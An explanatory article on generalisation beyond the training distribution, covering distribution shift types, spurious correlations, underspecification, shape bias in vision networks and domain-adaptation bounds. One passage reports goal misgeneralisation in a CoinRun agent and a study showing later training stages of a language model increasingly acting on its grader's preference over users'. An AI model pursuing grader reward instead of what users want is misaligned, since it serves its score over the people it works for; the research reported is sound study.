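# Data fitting, domain adaptation and the limits of generalisation beyond the training distribution

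## What does it mean to generalise beyond the training distribution?

In machine learning, a computer program's behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. An engineer who wants a program to recognise road signs collects thousands of photographs, labels each with the name of its sign, and adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The program is useful only if it also gives right answers on new photographs. Researchers call this ability generalisation. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) illustrates an easier and a harder form of generalisation with a translation program trained on United Nations (UN) documents. New UN documents come from the same source as the old ones, so translating them well is in-distribution generalisation. Requests from the public are more colloquial and use words at different frequencies, so translating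 them well is out-of-distribution generalisation.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl contrasts data fitting with data interpreting. Critics who follow him argue that fitting a model to examples, and then adapting the fit to each new setting, fails once conditions differ from those the data covered. Others reply that recent AI systems disprove this by winning at unfamiliar games and solving open problems in mathematics.

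### Plain training and the held-out test

A model, in this setting, is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (the pixels of a photograph, say) and returns a prediction $f(x)$. The right answer is the label $y$. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on how bad a prediction is; the simplest one is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training distribution $P(X,Y)$ is the probability distribution from which the training examples come, and it gives the chance of each combination of input and label. What the engineer would like to make small is the risk, the average loss over that whole distribution:

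$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows $P$. The engineer has only a sample of $n$ labelled examples, and so works with the average training error:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation, or plain training for short, means choosing the model with the lowest average training error from some family of models. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the usual justification. If the training examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the later test cases, the average training error approaches the true risk as the number of examples grows, so minimising one roughly minimises the other.

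There is a catch even here. A flexible enough model can memorise its examples, so a low training error may mean little. Engineers therefore set aside some labelled data, keep it out of training and measure the error there. The guarantee behind this practice is short enough to state in full. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives it from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities. For a fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, and $m$ held-out examples drawn independently from $P$, the measured error $\hat R_{\text{test}}(f)$ satisfies

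$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_{\text{test}}(f) - R_P(f)| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

With 10,000 test photographs, the measured error rate lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% probability. The margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of photographs, so halving it takes four times as many. Hardt and Recht (2021) warn in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that an engineer who repeatedly uses the same test set to pick the best of many models loses this guarantee, because the chosen model is no longer independent of the test data.

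The inequality holds whatever is inside the model, which makes it remarkably strong. But the quantity it pins down is $R_P$, the risk under the training distribution. If the model goes into use under another distribution $Q$, a million more test photographs from the original collection would measure $R_P$ more exactly and would still give no information about $R_Q$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the difference as a separate term,

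$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where $\Delta$ is the price of changing distributions. The equation is bookkeeping, since $\Delta$ is by definition whatever makes it true. Its use is to show which part classical theory controls (the first) and which part needs further assumptions. Arjovsky puts the point historically: plain training was never meant as a method for out-of-distribution problems, and its theory presupposes many independent examples from a single source.

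According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the two are similar, but the ranking of models does. Researchers built ImageNot to be the same size as ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the well-known model designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Because the designs were retrained on the new data, this result does not show that a model fitted to one dataset will work on another without retraining.

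### How a distribution can shift

A distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$. To sort shifts into types, researchers split the joint probability of input and label in one of two ways,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y),$$

and ask which factor has changed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same: $P(X) \ne Q(X)$ but $P(Y\mid X) = Q(Y\mid X)$. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images.

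In label shift, the distribution of labels changes, $P(Y) \ne Q(Y)$, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, $P(X\mid Y) = Q(X\mid Y)$. Sinha and colleagues imagine a pedestrian detector moved to a country where pedestrians are more common but look the same.

Conditional shift is a change in the relation between $X$ and $Y$, so that $P(Y\mid X) \ne Q(Y\mid X)$. It is also called concept shift or concept drift (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*). Tamang and colleagues give the example of models that predict electricity demand from the time of use, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Demand can then differ even when these inputs are the same.

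These types overlap more than their formulas suggest. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that $P(Y\mid X)$ can change under label shift. Suppose that a blurry shape appears in half of all image patches that contain a pedestrian and in 5% of those that do not. If one patch in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a patch with this shape contains one about 9% of the time. If one in ten does, the figure is 53%. The more likely label for the same patch has changed from "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian", although pedestrians look the same as before. Label shift is still the milder case because knowing the new label frequencies is enough to correct the predictions.

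An engineer also cannot always tell which type of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* considers a setting where the new data have no labels, and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from label shift using the data alone. The engineer must therefore assume one or the other. According to Zhao, the most common mistake in the field is to name a shift without checking whether the part assumed to be stable really is. Background knowledge helps somewhat. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) observes that changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision, because people label images consistently, whereas changes in the relation between input and label are common in tabular data, where important variables are often missing.

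### Support

Covariate shift can mean that some inputs have become more frequent, or that inputs now occur that never did before. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with non-zero probability. With continuous inputs, however, any single exact value has probability zero, so Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, include a point in the support if every region around it, however small, has positive probability.

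Outside the support of $P$, the conditional probability $P(Y\mid X)$ has no determinate value, because one can set it to anything without changing any probability concerning the training data. Under this definition, then, the question of whether the rule has changed has no answer for an input outside the training support. Chen and Xia show that older measures of conditional shift become arbitrary there. Their own measure pairs inputs in the new distribution with inputs in the old one, mostly near neighbours, and compares the labels across each pair. This gives a definite value, but one that depends on what counts as near.

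### With or without data from the new setting

The source domain is the setting that supplied the labelled training data, and the target domain is the setting in which the model must work. In domain adaptation, as *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines it, the engineer trains on labelled source data and also has target data, usually without labels. In domain generalisation, the engineer has no target data during training, so the model must handle domains absent from its training data.

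Sinha and colleagues' drone company would face a domain adaptation problem if it could pay for a few trial flights in a new country before opening for business there. Images from those flights would show how the inputs there differ, but without labels the company could not tell whether the right answers differ too. If it could not pay for trial flights, it would face a domain generalisation problem. It would have to look for whatever holds in all the countries it already serves and trust that this holds in the next one. According to Tamang and colleagues, adaptation assumes that the target inputs are shifted but overlap with the source inputs, while generalisation treats the target inputs as entirely unknown.

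Entirely unknown cannot mean entirely unrestricted. Arjovsky scores a model by its worst risk over a family $\mathcal{E}$ of possible environments,

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^e(f),$$

and everything then hangs on what the family contains. If it includes environments unrelated to the training data, no method can succeed, a point on which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, agree. If it is too narrow, as Zhao notes, it may leave out the very shift that matters in use. The maximum is a choice as well. A model can have a fine average over likely environments and a terrible worst case, so two people may disagree about whether it generalises without disagreeing about any measurement.

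### New mix, new region, new rule

Broad categories are easier to use than the probability formulas when weighing evidence. For example, a road-sign classifier might be trained only on photographs from one country, with 90% taken by day, 10% at night, and none showing snow.

As the nights lengthen in winter, the classifier receives mostly night photographs. Its error rate can rise even though only the mix of familiar cases has changed. If it errs on 2% of day photographs and 10% of night ones, its overall error rises from 2.8% on the training mix to 6.8% when six in ten photographs are taken at night. The engineer could have calculated this in advance from data they already had.

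Suppose an engineer trains a sign classifier on photographs that include no snow-covered signs. Signs half covered in snow lie outside the support of the training distribution, in a new region of inputs. Their meanings haven't changed, and the classifier may well do fine, but the engineer cannot tell from the original photographs whether it will.

Finally, the manufacturer exports the classifier to a country where some of the same shapes and colours have different meanings, so the rule is new. The photographs can look ordinary, but the classifier misreads those signs because it still applies the meanings from home. A rule can also be new because it was unknown from the start, as in a game without instructions.

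A new mix is covariate or label shift inside the old support, a new region is a shift of inputs beyond it, and a new rule is conditional shift in the strong sense. The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. By Chen and Xia's argument, a new region and a new rule cannot be told apart in principle where the supports do not meet. A foreign sign of a shape never seen before, for example, is both. Rare and absent inputs differ only in degree, and Sinha and colleagues note that a model may do badly on rare inputs even without a shift. They also report that researchers have no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data. And since no two photographs match pixel for pixel, whether a picture falls in a new region depends on the features used to describe it. The three cases are still worth distinguishing in practice because they call for different evidence and different remedies.

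Real shifts usually combine them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. To divide up such a loss they construct a shared distribution $S$, concentrated on the kinds of people common in both states. Writing $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ for the model's expected loss on people of type $x$ in the old and the new state, they split the increase in risk exactly:

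$$R_Q - R_P = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big).$$

The first bracket grows if Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found hard in West Virginia, which is a new mix. The engineer can give such people more weight in training. The middle bracket compares similar people in the two states, and grows if they are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland, which is a new rule. The engineer then needs fresh labels from Maryland, or extra variables that account for the difference. The last bracket covers people who are rare or missing in the West Virginia data, which is close to a new region, and the remedy is to survey them. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the first and last brackets is somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on how one builds $S$. The middle bracket can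 also detect a changed rule only among the kinds of people found in both states.

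## Why does a good fit leave behaviour in new conditions undetermined?

Two models can fit the same data equally well and still give different answers elsewhere. Suppose one in a thousand of the road-sign photographs shows snow. Model $f$ reads snowy signs as well as any others. Model $g$ misreads every snowy sign but otherwise gives the same answers as $f$. On the training distribution, their error rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the 1.4-point margin of error for a test on 10,000 photographs. In a mountain town where snow covers 40% of the signs, the rates can differ by 40 points.

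To put this generally, let $A$ be any set of inputs, and let $f$ and $g$ agree everywhere outside it. With the simple 0-or-1 loss,

$$|R_P(f)-R_P(g)| \le P(A), \qquad |R_Q(f)-R_Q(g)| \le Q(A),$$

where $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ are the shares of inputs that fall in $A$ in training and in use. Nothing ties the second share to the first. If $P(A)=0$, as it is outside the training support, the two models have exactly the same risk in training, and no number of further examples from $P$ will separate them. The argument requires only that the family of models be flexible enough to contain both. Neural networks, which compute their answers through layers of simple units with adjustable connection strengths called weights, generally are.

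### The coloured digits

Besides gaps in the data, misleading correlations within it can also make a model fail in new conditions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A classifier can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

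They turned the idea into an experiment using MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Images of the digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and images of 5 to 9 get the label 1. The researchers then flip a random quarter of the labels, so that the shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. Finally, they colour each image according to its resulting label, green for 0 and red for 1, but use the wrong colour for 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in a second training set and 90% in the test set. If the two training sets are equal in size, colour predicts the label 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test, where shape still predicts it 75% of the time.

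A rule that reads only the colour has a training error of 15%, against 25% for a rule that reads only the shape, so plain training favours colour. One might hope that a model using both would be safer. It is not. For a given label, shape and colour go wrong independently of each other. They point to different labels in 32.5% of the training images, and in those cases the probability that colour is right is

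$$\frac{0.85\times 0.25}{0.85\times 0.25+0.15\times 0.75}\approx 0.65.$$

So the best policy in training is to use both features but follow colour whenever the two disagree. This produces the same labels as colour alone, so it is also right 10% of the time in the test.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that reads only colour (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Rule that reads only shape (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
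| Network, plain training on coloured images (measured) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network, plain training on greyscale images (measured) | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on the coloured images had accuracies close to the calculated values. Its training accuracy was a little above 85%, probably because it memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. Its test accuracy was well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

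More data of the same kind does not help. With very few examples, shape might fit better than colour by luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that shape fits at least as well on $n$ examples is at most $e^{-0.005n}$, which is below 1% for 1,000 examples and about 2 in $10^{22}$ for 10,000. A bigger training set therefore makes the choice of colour more certain. A held-out test drawn from the same mix would not reveal the problem either, because it would also show an accuracy of about 85%.

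The failure in new conditions comes from choosing the predictor with the lowest training error, not from a quirk of the network. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows this by replacing the images with two bits, one for the answer that the shape suggests and one for the colour. When the link between colour and label reverses, the predictor with the lowest training error is wrong 90% of the time.

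Every combination of shape and colour occurs in the training images, so the test images don't come from a new region of the input space. The test changes how colour relates to the label but leaves the relation between shape and label the same, and nothing in the pooled training data indicates which relation will last. Keeping the two training sets separate provides a hint, because the accuracy of colour as a predictor varies between them while that of shape does not. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation, uses this difference.

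The example is artificial. Its designers chose the noise and the colours so that plain training would fail. It proves that a model can fit its training data well and still learn a bad rule, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real data.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the digits example, relying on colour gives the lowest training error, but often several models fit equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They looked for this by training the same design repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting weights.

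The resulting models had nearly identical held-out scores. D'Amour and colleagues then gave them stress tests, which use inputs altered or selected to probe a particular condition. The tests for object recognition included pixelated and blurred photographs. The tests for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina included pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Scores varied more from seed to seed on the stress tests than on the held-out data, by an amount that depended on the test.

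A random seed contains no information about eyes or cameras, so if changing the seed changes a model's accuracy on a new camera, the data, design and training procedure did not determine how the model would perform on it. With the coloured digits, by contrast, test accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.6 points over ten runs of plain training, so the training criterion did determine the outcome, although it was the wrong one.

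When a training procedure is underspecified, an engineer can train several models, stress-test them and keep the one that does best, with little or no loss of held-out accuracy. With the coloured digits, the engineer has to accept a lower held-out score, 75% instead of 85%, to get a rule that keeps working when conditions change. Anyone who ranks models by held-out score alone would reject that rule. Stress tests also cover only the conditions that somebody thought of, so they can miss an unnoticed difference in a hospital's scanner.

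### Shortcuts and the pull of simple features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under other conditions. The colour of the digits and the pasture behind the cow are both shortcuts. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that if a model has more weights than the data can determine, the usual methods settle on the simplest solution that fits. Shortcuts are often simpler to detect than the thing of interest, so training can favour a shortcut over a lasting feature that fits the data equally well.

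A model with only two weights is enough to show a version of this. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Let shape be a faint feature with the value $y$, let colour be a strong one with the value $10y$, and let the prediction be $w_1\cdot\text{shape}+w_2\cdot\text{colour}$. Any weights with $w_1+10w_2=1$ fit the data perfectly. They include $(1, 0)$, which uses shape alone, and $(0, 0.1)$, which uses colour alone. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If it starts from zero, every step changes $w_2$ ten times as much as $w_1$, and the process ends at

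$$w_1=\frac{1}{101},\qquad w_2=\frac{10}{101}.$$

Colour now supplies 99% of the prediction. If its link with the label reverses, the prediction for an image with $y=1$ changes from 1 to $(1-100)/101\approx-0.98$, which has the wrong sign. If the engineer had measured colour on a scale a hundred times smaller, so that its value was $0.1y$, shape would have supplied the 99% and the reversal would have barely changed the prediction. The training data would have carried the same information either way.

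In ordinary photographs, cat shapes come with cat fur, so a held-out test can't show whether a network recognises cats by shape or by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) suggested that texture is the easier feature for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up an answer from small patches of an image and were then the main type of network for vision. Networks limited to small patches still did well on ImageNet, so recognising textures might be enough for the task. To test this, Geirhos, Bethge and colleagues made images with conflicting cues, such as the silhouette of a cat filled with elephant skin. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, people went by shape almost every time, while four networks tended to go by texture.

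Networks still had trouble recognising whole shapes in September 2026, when Mugihiko Kato, Biyu J. He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people with over 200 networks that differed widely in design and training. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the team altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes with no internal structure, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third group showed many small objects side by side, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network fully reproduced the human pattern of recognition across all these conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

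*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (PLOS ONE, May 2026) reports a similar gap. The researchers gave objects the texture of other objects, and in one condition only the outer contour conveyed the shape. In that condition, people identified the shape correctly in 87% of trials. Five top-performing networks did so in 35% of trials on average, and in another 27% their answer matched the texture. People were told to go by shape (or, in other trials, by texture), while the networks had no instructions. But even if either answer counts as correct for the networks, they reach only 61%.

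*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of scores that are equal in one condition and differ in another. It compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on 12 categories of everyday objects, such as bananas and shovels. Both had perfect scores on full-colour images, but the networks scored far lower than the people on highly fragmented black-and-white versions.

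People have an advantage in such comparisons because they have seen shadows, line drawings and cartoons all their lives, whereas a network trained on photographs may not have been given a silhouette before the test. Its poor score on these unfamiliar inputs shows that fitting photographs does not determine how a network treats outlines. The score does not show whether the same network could learn to treat them as people do.

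### Undetermined goals

The same gap appears when a system learns to act instead of to label. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

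The rival goals are harder to distinguish in language models. A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to serve its users will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives a programming example. If researchers convince a model that its grader favours one way of writing loops and the model adopts it, the model may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore instil two conflicting beliefs, one about what the grader wants and another about what users or developers want, by training the model further on invented documents that present both as facts. They then observe which belief the model acts on. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages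 of one training run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often, so continued training had moved the model towards one of two goals that might have looked the same in ordinary use.

### What narrows the choice

A defender of data fitting can accept the algebra above but object that nobody picks a model at random from those that fit the data. The engineers' choices of design, training procedure and data each favour some solutions over others. For example, the model with two weights had infinitely many perfect fits, but gradient descent starting from zero always reaches the same one.

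Researchers disagree about which of these choices matters most for recognising shape. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks in which information flows only from input to output will stay biased towards texture whatever data they are trained on, and that only new architectures can change this. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, similarly presents the *iScience* result as a problem of structure rather than data or scale. But comparing trained networks cannot establish this, because it does not show what the same designs would do after different training.

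There is also evidence that different training helps. Adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the training photographs, and cropping them less severely, makes convolutional networks classify images with conflicting cues by shape most of the time. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), networks began to approach human scores on fragmented objects only when their training sets reached about 5 billion images. The content of the training images also matters. Doshi (2025) studied whether networks can group aligned pieces of edge into a longer contour. According to the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, networks trained on the contours that people find easiest could handle a wide range of curvatures, but training on other curvatures did not give the same flexibility.

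The training objective also matters. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests networks on pairs of images with the same local textures but differently arranged parts, so that each image shows a different object. Scores varied widely, and the best came from transformers, a newer design, trained without labels or by matching images to text. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) found that most video recognition networks generalised poorly when objects changed in appearance but not in motion. Networks trained as predictive world models, which learn to predict what comes next, generalised much better.

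These results show that the models that fit the training data are not all equally likely to be learned, but the favoured model may still be the wrong one. In the two-weight example, gradient descent predictably produced a model that relied on colour. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, models with the same design, training procedure and data still behaved differently in new conditions when only the random seed changed. A built-in preference helps when it favours features that stay predictive in new conditions, and a good fit to the training data is no evidence that it does.

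Greater variety in the data works more directly, because it can change which rule fits best. Suppose the engineer replaces a share $q$ of the coloured digits in training with images on which colour is right only 10% of the time. Colour's accuracy over the whole collection becomes $0.85-0.75q$, which drops below shape's 75% once $q$ passes about 13%. Just beyond that point, shape has the lowest training error, with no change to the network or the procedure. In CoinRun, where the two goals earned equal reward, fewer exceptions were enough. The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. But both changes require someone to know which correlation to break.

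## When can unlabelled data from a new domain guarantee success?

An engineer who cannot predict how a new setting will differ can usually still collect inputs from it. Foreign road signs are easy to photograph, for example, but labelling the photographs with their meanings may take a local expert. Domain adaptation usually means trying to do without such labels, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely what labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee together.

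### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result. Let $P$ be the source distribution, $Q$ the target distribution and $\mathcal H$ the family of models from which the engineer chooses. With the 0-or-1 loss, every model $f$ in the family satisfies

$$R_Q(f)\;\le\; R_P(f)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

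The term $R_P(f)$ is the error on the source domain, which a held-out test can estimate.

The distance $d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)$ compares the two input distributions:

$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)=2\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|P(h\neq h')-Q(h\neq h')\big|.$$

$P(h\neq h')$ is the share of source inputs on which two models $h$ and $h'$ disagree, and $Q(h\neq h')$ is the same share in the target domain. The distance is twice the largest gap between these shares for any pair of models in the family. It doesn't depend on labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. The estimate is reliable only if the family has a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Engineers often approximate the distance by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, since the better it does, the further apart the domains are.

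The last term is the lowest joint error that any one model in the family can reach:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big].$$

Suppose that in both countries one photograph in ten shows the same sign, but its meaning differs between them. A single model must misread that sign in at least one country, so $\lambda$ is at least 10%, even if the source error and the distance are both close to zero. The foreign photographs would look the same if the meanings agreed, so in general nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without target labels (Stavropoulos, 2026, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*).

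The proof compares $f$ with $h^*$, the model with the lowest joint error. The target error of $f$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the share of target inputs on which $f$ and $h^*$ disagree. That share exceeds the share of source inputs on which they disagree by at most half the distance. On a source input, $f$ and $h^*$ can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most $R_P(f)+R_P(h^*)$. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

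If the distance and $\lambda$ are both small, a model that does well on the source domain also does well on the target domain without adaptation. In a 2012 talk, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David remarked that one can read such guarantees as showing when domain adaptation is unnecessary.

### Two impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift, the assumption that the same rule links inputs to labels in both domains, does not guarantee success when combined with only a small distance between the domains or only a small $\lambda$. In either case, for any method and any sample size, there is a target task that meets the assumptions but on which, with probability at least one half, the method errs on at least half of the inputs, about as many as random guessing would.

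Their simplest example consists of points on a line, say 200 of them, numbered 0 to 199. The 100 even points form the target domain and are all labelled 1, while the 100 odd points form the source domain and are all labelled 0. The family contains the threshold models, each of which assigns 1 to every point left of some cut-off and 0 to the rest.

Two threshold models disagree only on the points between their cut-offs. The numbers of even and odd points in that stretch differ by at most one, so the shares differ by at most 1/100 and the distance between the domains is only 0.02. But no threshold model does well on both domains. A cut-off just after point 0 gets every source point right and 99 of the 100 target points wrong, for a joint error of 0.99. Moving the cut-off to the right adds a source error for each target error it removes, so $\lambda=0.99$.

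Plain training on the source data can produce the model that labels everything 0. This model has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The bound is also $0+0.01+0.99=1$, so it is tight in this case.

Covariate shift holds here because no point belongs to both domains, so no point has conflicting labels. The example still works if every point has a tiny probability in both domains, because for any given sample size that probability can be so small that the extra points will almost certainly not appear in the sample. The arrangement is also fairly close to real data, since photographs never repeat pixel for pixel, and a sign at home and a sign abroad can look nearly alike and mean opposite things.

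To prove that covariate shift and a small distance are not enough, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues keep the source data and the unlabelled target points fixed and consider two possible target labellings, one that labels every even point 1 and another that labels every even point 0. Both agree with the source data and satisfy covariate shift. A method receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them. Whatever model it returns is right about each even point under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more. This is true of every possible sample, so for one of the labellings the error rate is 50% or more with probability at least one half.

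Zhao generalises the argument to any region $A$ that the source data do not cover. If the target labels in $A$ can be anything, two tasks can match on all the source data and differ throughout $A$, and on one of them the model errs on at least $Q(A)/2$ of the target inputs. In the mountain town, where snow covers 40% of the signs, this lower bound is 20%. To guarantee a lower error, the engineer has to assume something about how snowy signs relate to clear ones, and unlabelled photographs of the town cannot confirm that assumption.

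### When re-weighting helps and when it hurts

Re-weighting is the most direct way to use unlabelled target data in training. The engineer gives each source example a weight, so that the source inputs as a whole resemble the target inputs, and then minimises the weighted error. If night photographs make up 10% of the source data and 60% of the target data, each night photograph counts six times and each day photograph four ninths of a time. In general the weight is $Q(x)/P(x)$. Under covariate shift, and if the source domain covers every target input,

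$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\frac{Q(X)}{P(X)}\,\ell(f(X),Y)\right],$$

so the weighted source error estimates the target error without any target labels.

Two further examples by Ben-David and colleagues show how important those conditions are. The inputs are now numbers between 0 and 1, and the models are still threshold models. The source inputs are spread evenly over the whole range. Their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 elsewhere. The target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.

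Plain training puts the cut-off at 0.7 because it then errs only on the top 10% of source inputs, whereas a cut-off at 1 would err on the 20% between 0.7 and 0.9. The trained model therefore gives every target input the label 0. Re-weighting removes all source examples below 0.9. The remaining examples have the label 1, so the cut-off moves to 1 and every target input gets the label 1. Which model is right depends on the target labels.

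| Labels of the target inputs | Target error, plain training | Target error, re-weighting | $\lambda$ before re-weighting | $\lambda$ after re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1, as in the source (Example 7) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| All 0 (Example 8) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

An engineer would have the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data in both tasks, and could not tell from them whether re-weighting would remove all the error or create it. Re-weighting reduces the distance to zero in both tasks, but in Example 8 it also raises $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1. Stavropoulos states that, in general, choosing weights to shrink the distance can increase the joint error by any amount, and the engineer cannot observe the increase.

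Re-weighting assumes covariate shift, which Example 8 breaks by giving inputs above 0.9 the label 1 in the source domain and 0 in the target domain. The proof that covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ are not enough restores the assumption by interleaving points again. Above 0.9, source inputs now fall only on the odd points of a fine grid and target inputs only on the even points. The even points can then all have the label 1 or all have the label 0 without contradicting the source data, so covariate shift holds either way. A good joint model also exists either way, with its cut-off at 1 in one case and at 0.7 in the other, and narrowing the intervals at the top makes its joint error as small as one likes. The engineer can therefore be certain that some model does well in both domains and still be unable to tell which one.

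### The price in data

In these proofs the source domain misses the target inputs, or nearly does. If it covered them properly, one might expect enough data to settle the matter. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the amount needed can be absurd. Their theorem, in the form that Ben-David gave in the talk, grants the engineer a great deal. Covariate shift holds. Every possible input is at least half as likely in the source domain as in the target domain. The engineer even knows a family with a VC dimension of just 1 that contains a perfect model for the target domain. Yet there are such families for which no method can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, if the source and target samples together contain fewer than

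$$\sqrt{\big(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)\,|\mathcal X|}$$

examples, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible inputs.

For black-and-white images of only 8 by 8 pixels, $|\mathcal X|$ is $2^{64}$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, the formula gives about 3.3 billion examples. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the MNIST digits, it gives roughly $10^{118}$. The square root is familiar from the birthday problem, since a source sample and a target sample begin to share inputs at about this size. With smaller samples, covariate shift places almost no constraint on the data at hand, because it only concerns inputs that occur in both domains.

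Ben-David and Urner also found methods that, in some settings, need hardly more data than the lower limit. Most of those data can be unlabelled target inputs, and the methods need only as many labelled source examples as ordinary learning would. Unlabelled target data can therefore provably help, although the quantities required are large.

Source data alone are enough under a different condition. If every input is at least $C$ times as likely in the source domain as in the target domain, and covariate shift holds, then

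$$R_Q(f)\le \frac{R_P(f)}{C}.$$

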